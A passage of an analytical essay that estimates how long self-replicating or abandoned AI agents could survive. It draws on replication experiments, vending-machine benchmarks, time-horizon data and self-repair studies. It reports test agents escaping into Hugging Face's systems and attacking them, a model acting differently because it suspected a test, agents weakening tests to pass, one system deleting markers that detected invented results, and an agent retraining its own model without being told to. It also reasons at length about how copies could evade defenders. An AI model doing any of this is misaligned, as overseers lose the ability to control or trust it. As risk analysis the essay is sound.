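Agents can also pass on what they learn. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies, and success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Copying the notes takes almost no resources, but agents would copy a mistaken note just as easily, and the tests covered too few generations to show whether errors build up over months.

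Natural selection might make agents better at spreading, as some researchers expect. Agents whose text files happen to help them spread would leave more copies, and those copies would inherit the files. But most changes to a working system don't improve it, and most lineages in nature die out. Model weights that are copied exactly don't evolve. In the laboratory study *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a model writes a program that copies its weights with small random changes. Each new model must then write its own copying program, and if that program doesn't run, the line ends.

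### Whether many copies would be safer than one

A population of copies spreads its risks only if the copies can fail separately. Suppose each of ten copies has a 20% chance of surviving for a year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 89%. If all ten depend on the same company account, and that account has a 20% chance of staying open, the chance that any survive is at most 20%.

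Real populations would be somewhere in between. The Palisade agents gave their copies different settings and start-up files, so one small change in their environment would not necessarily break them all. But all those copies used the same program to run the model, so a flaw in that program would have affected every one. Defenders found such shared weaknesses even in peer-to-peer botnets. An agent that rewrote its own software could reduce this problem but might also break working copies.

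Sceptics add that a larger population is easier to detect. Each copy uses electricity and chips, makes network connections and may attack other machines, and any of these can reveal it. Detection limits growth more than survival, because defenders could find nearly all of a large population and still miss a few copies, as they did for years with Conficker. Any remaining copy that could still spread might start the growth again.

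Another objection is that rogue agents would soon be irrelevant unless they improved as fast as the leading AI companies, with far fewer chips. This is a strong argument about power, but it matters less for survival, since Slammer lasted for over eight years without improving. Defenders' tools do improve, however, and newer AI models can find and fix weaknesses. An agent that kept its original model would therefore probably be removed more and more quickly, and each of its attempts would be less likely to succeed over time.

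## How long AI agents have worked without people so far

Slammer could run for years without judgement because it only repeated one action. An AI agent has to keep choosing its next step, and one mistake can spoil everything that follows. The longest replication experiment lasted seven days. Most of the evidence for longer periods comes from simulated businesses, where a model can work through months of trading in a few hours.

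### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine models on running a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day for the machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each task was easy, but the agent had to keep doing them all. Each action took some simulated time, and a run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it had a notepad and databases for storing older information.

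Each model ran five times, and one person did the same job for five hours. The table shows some of the results. Net worth is cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

| Who ran the machine | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Human (one session) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
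| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |

On average, the best model earned far more than the person, but it sold nothing in at least one run. Every model had runs that went wrong, and the models rarely recovered.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misread a rule, taking ten days without sales to mean bankruptcy. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that the business was closed. When a $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

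Most of the failed agents were still running but no longer doing their job, like infected machines that have lost their control server. Lack of money did not cause these collapses. By the formula T = B / c, $500 covers the fee for 250 days without a sale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run still ended with $476. A full memory doesn't seem to have caused them either, since Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and the point at which a model's history outgrew its context window.

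### Lasting a simulated year

Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson work, made *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version of Vending-Bench that lasts a full simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. An agent that sells nothing now runs out of money before the end of the year. But the agents have better tools for notes and reminders, so not all of the improvement since 2025 comes from the models.

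GPT-6 Astra leads the published ranking with an average of $15,515 at the end of the year. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to work at a steady rate all year, whereas in 2025 every model's activity fell over time.

The spread of the results also suggests that the collapses have stopped, at least for the leader, GPT-6 Astra. Andon Labs reports its average over five runs with a margin of ±$1,074. If one of those runs had ended with nothing, the margin would be at least three times as large, whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. But a model that collapsed in one run out of ten would still have a 59% chance of getting through five runs without a collapse.

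Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, but Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest public models, came only 12th. Its training data had apparently included the paper about the test, and it suspected throughout that it was being tested. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount. An agent in real use could treat a genuine emergency as a test.

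These models are still a long way from running the business well. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. An agent needs much less to survive, since it only has to cover its costs. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which also managed Anthropic's copying test, averaged $8,314.

*AutoVend* (2026) lists similar tests that researchers have since built around online stores and a supermarket. It points out that an agent's final balance does little to explain why it succeeded or failed. An agent could finish with a profit after nearly collapsing several times.

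All these years are simulated. In the original test, most runs took only five to ten hours of real time, too short for the software around the agent to change much. The results therefore show whether a model can stay on course through thousands of steps, but provide very little evidence about software rot.

### Real shops with people behind them

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison writes in *Project Vend* that the model could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the company's chat system, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. By August 2025 there were seven such shops in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock and how much to charge, but the shops were never unattended,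 because people helped with orders and restocked them for a fee when an agent asked.

In a similar trial at a newspaper, one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000. Futurism reports that the shop bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was financially ruined. The second agent evidently did not supervise the first as a person would have.

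In a newer test, agents invent their own businesses and run them with real money instead of operating a vending machine. Eight of the businesses listed on the page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. One, which offers same-day printed funeral programmes, accounted for $503 of the losses. This evidence is early, and new businesses often lose money at first, but it suggests that profits in a simulation are a poor guide to whether an agent could pay for its own server.

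### The time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of how long an AI agent can work is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

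The time horizon doesn't measure how long a model runs. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take 30 minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours, or it may take longer than the person.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

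The trend is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

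The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, partly because the models' vision was poor. In the November tests, models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

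Everyday work also seems to be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An abandoned agent would face the same messy conditions and have nobody to ask for help.

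### A long task and an unattended year

Suppose that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing an amount of work t, measured in skilled-human time, is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the time horizon. This is the same decay that describes a shrinking botnet, with the time horizon as the half-life. With a horizon of 27 hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing about nine hours of work, but it reaches 99% only for tasks of up to 23 minutes. For a full week of work, 168 hours, its chance is a little over 1%.

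An unattended agent may not have to work all the time, though. If upkeep takes ten minutes of skilled work a day, or 61 hours a year, the agent has a 21% chance of surviving the year without a fatal mistake. If upkeep takes an hour a day, the chance falls to about one in 12,000. How long an agent lasts therefore depends at least as much on the upkeep it needs as on its time horizon. An agent that sits on a stable machine and does almost nothing could outlast a much more capable one that runs a business.

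The formula probably underestimates survival, because most mistakes are not fatal. An agent can fix a failed restart or a wrong setting later if it notices the problem. If the agent repaired nine out of ten otherwise fatal mistakes, its chance of surviving a year with an hour of upkeep a day would rise to 39%. Kwa and colleagues credited much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, both of which a long-running agent needs.

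The formula is too optimistic in other respects. A METR task has clear instructions and an end, and somebody has checked that it makes sense. An abandoned agent has to notice by itself that a certificate is about to expire or that a supplier has changed its terms. Nobody checks its work, so a mistake can stay in its notes for months and affect later decisions. The chance of a mistake would then rise over time, as it apparently did in the 2025 vending-machine runs, instead of staying constant.

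### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident shows how long a large group of agents can stay active without anyone directing it, but published durations differ because they measure different things.

| What is timed | Dates in 2026 | Duration |
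|---|---|---|
| Earliest related activity to the end of the peak | May to 13 July | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Start of the experiments to the discovery by OpenAI | 8 to 20 July | 12 days |
| Start of the experiments to the end of the peak | 8 to 13 July | About 5 days |
| Actions that Hugging Face recorded | Around 11 to 13 July | 2.5 days |

The dates in the first two rows come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the figure of two and a half days, during which Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, and puts the start of the incident on 9 July. The one-day difference may come from time zones or from counting a different event as the start, since the agents first contacted each other on the evening of 8 July.

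*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the period up to 13 July. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, with about 25 recorded actions per participant.

The group generally outlasted its individual agents. New agents joined when OpenAI launched more sets on 10 and 11 July. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little the agents could use. OpenAI did not deliberately stop the activity, because the company found out only on 20 July, a week after the peak.

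The agents ran on OpenAI's computers at its expense, and its experiments supplied new agents to replace those whose runs had ended, so the incident doesn't show how long agents would survive in the wild. If OpenAI had closed the experiments on 9 July, no agents would have been left to carry on. Mirai's copies likewise depended on their operators' servers for replacements. The week's delay is more relevant to survival, because it shows that even a leading AI company can fail to notice what hundreds of its own agents are doing.

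### What ended the runs

The most common internal cause of failure in the vending-machine tests was losing track of the state of the business. An agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, or forgot an order it had placed. Better notes reduce this problem only if the agent reads them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day, even in its good runs, and never reread any of them.

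After something went wrong, an agent would often try the same step again or write increasingly urgent messages to people who could not help, instead of checking whether it had understood the situation correctly. Other agents became passive. For long stretches, o3-mini did little except wait for the next day while the fee reduced its balance.

Unlike the loss of a machine, this kind of failure may be reversible, because restarting a confused agent with a clean history could get it working again. But something has to recognise that the agent is stuck, and checking that the program is still running would not reveal this. An agent that reloads its old notes after the restart may also reload the mistake.

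In the vending-machine tests, five runs of one model under the same conditions could end very differently, so copies that use the same model do not all fail at the same moment. They are still likely to share misunderstandings, such as misreading a particular supplier's message whenever it arrives.

Many of the other runs ended because they used up their budgets. Sometimes the budget was money, but more often it was a limit the researchers had set on messages, tokens or time. Researchers can also stop an experiment at any point, and the seven-day replication runs ended when the planned seven days were up. A self-replicating agent on hijacked machines would have no such limits, though the machines' owners and defenders would want to remove it.

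Because of these limits, many of the published durations are minimums. A model that was still trading at the end of a simulated year might have failed the next day or continued for another ten years. To estimate a half-life, researchers would need many runs that continue until the agent fails, on real machines whose software changes. No experiment has yet done this for even a few months.

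## Whether AI models can repair and update their own code

An agent that runs unattended for long enough will need a repair. Without a maintainer, it would have to notice the fault, find its cause, write a fix, test it, and install it without breaking anything else. The best evidence on how well AI models do this comes from ordinary software work, because companies want agents to keep their websites and programs running. Several of the tests used models weaker than today's best, so current success rates are probably higher than those tests found.

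### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 90 problems in working test systems, from wrong settings to damaged disks. The agents diagnosed 38% to 73% of the problems correctly and repaired 40% to 79%, depending on the agent and the model. They did much worse when the cause was in the operating system or the hardware instead of the application.

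These agents were explicitly asked to deal with a particular failure. *SRE-Marathon*, by Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), tested agents that were not told anything was wrong. It ran two online shops and a ticket-booking system, and introduced about 60 faults into each over an hour, so that about six were active at a time. Every two minutes the agent started up, read the latest alerts and its own notes, and had to work out what had happened.

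The best of ten methods matched 78% of the faults to the right alerts and found the cause of 49%. But no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and the method that reached 2.4% was a fixed set of rules that used no AI model. With one of the two models tested, four methods left users at least 24% worse off than if nobody had intervened.

The test gave agents very little time. The test system removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and successful repairs typically took 7 to 13 minutes. One agent found the right service, tried three wrong repairs, and reached the correct one two minutes before time ran out. An abandoned program may have days to deal with an expired key, so the 2.4% figure is weak evidence of how many faults an agent could eventually fix.

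The effect of workload is more relevant to survival. A simple agent fully handled 16.7% of the faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full test. Tian and colleagues caution that the shorter runs also differed in other ways. As faults accumulated in the full test, the agents wrote many more reports but made hardly any more repairs.

### Repairs that hold

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair live applications that the researchers had broken in 20 different ways. Each agent had an hour to repair one application, and the repair counted only if the application stayed healthy through three minutes of traffic after the agent had finished. Depending on the task, the researchers also restarted the repaired service or triggered the fault again, and they checked that the agent had not damaged data or changed anything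 outside its task. The best combination of model and settings passed 64.3% of the time.

A correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to a correct repair. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which agents chose an invalid action for 40% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. In another study they cite, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated method managed 17.9%.

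### Updating broken dependencies

Software rot often starts when a program isn't updated to match changes in a library it uses. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) collected 203 real cases in which a new version of a library broke a program and a human programmer had to change the code. The best combination of model and tool, GPT-5.5 with GitHub's Copilot, repaired 100 of them, or 49.3%. These cases are harder than the average upgrade because the researchers left out upgrades that an automatic update tool could complete alone.

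The most common failure was an incomplete repair. In one case, a library had switched to a larger number format for its identifiers. Two agents adopted the new format in one part of the program but converted the numbers back to the old one in another. Many other repairs ran without errors but gave wrong results. In about 6% of the failed runs, the agent weakened or bypassed the tests, which would be especially harmful in an unattended program because nobody else would check the result.

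The best agent's success rate rose by 15%, to about 57% of cases, when Luo and colleagues told it to read the library's upgrade guide, update the whole program and test the changes.

A test can miss a fault even when it is run honestly. Luo and colleagues mention an automated upgrade, reported by Spotify in September 2026, that passed the company's safety checks but failed after deployment and affected users. An agent that has its own copies of its libraries can avoid this risk by not upgrading them, but it can't stop an online service from changing.

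### Many changes in a row

Years of upkeep require many repairs, each built on the earlier ones. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using 100 tasks drawn from the histories of real programs and spanning 233 days on average. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent compared the program with its target and listed what was missing, and another agent changed the code.

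Most of the 20 models broke previously working code in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, completed more than half of the tasks without doing so. Newer models always scored better overall than older ones from the same company. But every model had help that an abandoned agent would lack, because the tests for the finished program showed what still needed work.

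Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, studied how an agent's earlier mistakes affect its later work. They used 100 sequences of three real changes to Python programs. Agents made the second and third changes twice, starting once from the human developers' earlier work and once from their own. Agents finished with the new change and all the earlier ones working 33.6% of the time when they started from the developers' code, and 19.6% of the time when they started from their own.

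Nearly all of this difference came from faults the agents had left in their earlier code. In two thirds of the cases, the agent's code already failed the tests for earlier changes, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with everything working. When its earlier code had passed the tests, the agent built on it about as well as it built on the developers' code, at least over three changes.

The 1.9% doesn't show that the agents were unable to fix their old mistakes. Pan and colleagues hid the tests from them, didn't ask them to repair earlier mistakes, and gave them no memory of the previous task. An unattended agent would have the same difficulty, because it too would have to discover an old mistake before repairing it.

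### Systems that have changed themselves

In these tests the agents mostly repaired other people's programs, but some researchers have also let agents rewrite their own harness. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that raised its score on a sample of coding problems from 17% to 53% by doing this.

In May 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, which produced many versions of its own harness and tested each one. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on one coding benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another, although the underlying model never changed.

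Both systems could sort good changes from bad ones because they had a test with known answers. Even then, a bad change could score well. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results. An abandoned agent would rarely have a reliable test of whether a change will help it survive, and it may discover a harmful change only when something stops working.

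*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. The security company Irregular has shown how a routine repair can become a change to the agent itself. In its *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the same open-weight model ran both a coding agent and an application that translated plain requests into an invented database language. The researchers asked the agent to fix the application, which had answered none of the test questions correctly.

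The agent concluded that the problem was the model it shared with the application. It retrained the model and installed the new version, which then powered the application and all future instances of the agent. The researchers had given it the weights, the training tools and a way to install the result, but nobody had told it to retrain or replace anything. Agents were less likely to propose retraining when they could see a clear fix in the application. Capable models often proposed retraining without a hint, but they completed the whole update less reliably.

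Irregular also showed that such retraining can have side effects. In one test, the retrained model learned sensitive information and could repeat it later. In another, it stopped refusing certain requests it had been trained to refuse. Each change affected everything that ran on the shared model.

Malware developers have experimented with self-modification too. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence team described PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program designed to request harder-to-detect versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model. Google judged that the program was still in development, with no demonstrated ability to compromise a victim's device or network, and disabled the associated assets. A program that needs a company's model to rewrite itself loses this ability when the company cuts off its access.

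### What a repair can't reach

An agent can usually edit its harness, settings and notes, but many of the things that end a program are outside its code. Changing the software won't bring back a scrapped computer. More efficient code can make an agent's money last longer, but the agent will eventually need an income. Better code also won't reopen an account that a company has closed or satisfy a company's request for proof of identity.

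Ageing weights are a less absolute limit. A model's built-in knowledge stops at the end of its training, so the model gradually becomes less familiar with current software. It can partly make up for this by reading new documentation, and the retraining Irregular observed shows that an agent can sometimes update the weights too. *SIA-W* describes a system that improves its harness first and then its model's weights. On a test of classifying criminal charges, the system scored 16 percentage points higher when it changed both than when it changed the harness alone.

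*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited its weights directly and also worked on a damaged copy of itself. According to SnipVote (2026), a news digest written by AI models, the model had 27 billion parameters and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Smaller models broke themselves when they tried this, according to the same digest. These experiments show that a model can improve at a measured task, but not that it can keep up with several years of changes in the world.

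Another limit is that an agent can repair itself only while it is running. If a chip driver update breaks the software that loads the model, the agent stops too and can't fix the problem. Agents in the Palisade replication tests often solved problems of this kind, but they did so while setting up a new copy, when the original was still running on another machine.

### When faults arrive faster than repairs

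Whether self-repair is enough depends on how many faults the agent removes and how many it creates. Let a be the number of new faults a month from outside, and m the number of repairs the agent attempts. Each attempt fixes a fault with probability s and causes a new one with probability q. On average, the number of open faults then changes each month by

a − m × (s − q)

The agent keeps up only if m × (s − q) ≥ a. This resembles the condition b ≥ r for a spreading worm. The table uses invented numbers.

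| Situation | New faults a month (a) | Attempts a month (m) | Success rate (s) | Chance of causing a fault (q) | Monthly change in open faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful repairs | 4 | 10 | 60% | 10% | Falls by 1 |
| Careless repairs | 4 | 10 | 60% | 25% | Rises by 0.5 |
| Better model, but surroundings change twice as fast | 8 | 10 | 80% | 5% | Rises by 0.5 |

With careless repairs, six faults accumulate in a year, even though the repairs succeed as often as careful ones. If an agent causes faults more often than it fixes them, making more repairs leaves the code with more faults. The damage that most models did in the *SWE-CI* tasks therefore matters as much as the number of problems they solved.

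The formula treats all faults alike, but some faults can end the agent on their own. At four faults a month, an agent faces 48 a year. If every fault it doesn't fix in time is fatal, and it fixes 98% of them in time, its chance of surviving the year is 0.98^48, or about 38%. At 99.8%, the chance is 91%. Most real faults are much less serious, so an agent with a lower success rate could still last a long time. But the calculation shows why a good average score on repair tests is weak evidence of long survival.

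### Defenders use the same models

AI models also help the people who maintain the software around an agent. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch security flaws in open-source software. The systems ran without human help, according to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026). In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted new flaws. DARPA announced the winners in August 2025.

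Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, but official sources give different totals and therefore different percentages. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* gives a total of 63 challenges, which matches the 86% and 68% in DARPA's results. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and podcast give a total of 70 planted flaws.

| Result in the final | Number | Share of 63 | Share of 70 |
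|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 | 86% | 77% |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 | 68% | 61% |

DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but they patched 43 of those 54 flaws, which is 80%. By any of these measures, the systems had improved greatly since the August 2024 semifinal, when DARPA reported 37% of flaws found and 25% patched.

The average patch took 45 minutes, and each successful task cost about $152. A successful task could be a patch, a demonstration that a flaw was real, or another accepted result, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The total spending of $359,000 works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 distinct planted flaws that the teams patched, but this overstates the cost of a patch because the money also paid for the rest of the search.

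The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They supplied 11 patches, all for Java programs, and left the six flaws in C programs unpatched. In a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, the finalists found another 83 flaws in important software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Writing patches faster would make it harder for an agent to spread, but only after owners install them. Slammer, Conficker and WannaCry spread widely although fixes were already available. Suppose it takes ten days to write a patch and 90 days for a typical owner to install it. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the machine is vulnerable for 91 days instead of 100. Writing patches faster will matter most on systems that update themselves and least on the neglected computers where old worms survive.

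More frequent updates could also break an agent that depends on software its host's owner maintains. This would raise the number of new faults, a, even if nobody were looking for the agent. In the last row of the table, the agent's better model lets it remove 50% more faults a month, but it still falls behind because its surroundings change twice as fast.

AI can also add to the flaws that defenders have to fix. Clark and colleagues cite reports that AI-generated code contains 1.7 times as many defects as human-written code, and that 43% of AI-made changes get past testing and cause problems in working systems. If companies write more code this way, an agent may find new weaknesses even as defenders fix old ones. The available evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

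### Copies that fail together

Having more copies of a model would probably not solve the problem of failed repairs, because the copies would often fail on the same ones. Ten combinations of model and tools attempted each of the 203 dependency upgrades, with success rates between 26% and 49%. If their failures had been independent, all ten would have failed on fewer than two upgrades, but they all failed on 65. These combinations used models from three companies, and copies of a single model would probably have even more of their failures in common.

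Copies can also fail together because they share software, an online service or a model's habitual mistakes. No published study seems to have measured how often this happens to AI agents.

Self-repair adds another shared cause of failure, because copies may install the same faulty change. If every copy in a population installs the same change each week, and each change has a 1% chance of stopping them all, the population's chance of surviving a year is 0.99^52, or about 59%, whether it has ten copies or 10,000.

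A faulty change can also spread when a program copies itself. If each copy makes another copy every week and a fault takes four weeks to appear, one faulty copy will have become 16 by then. If each copy made its own changes, a bad one would stay within a single line of descent, but each line would have to develop every good repair separately.
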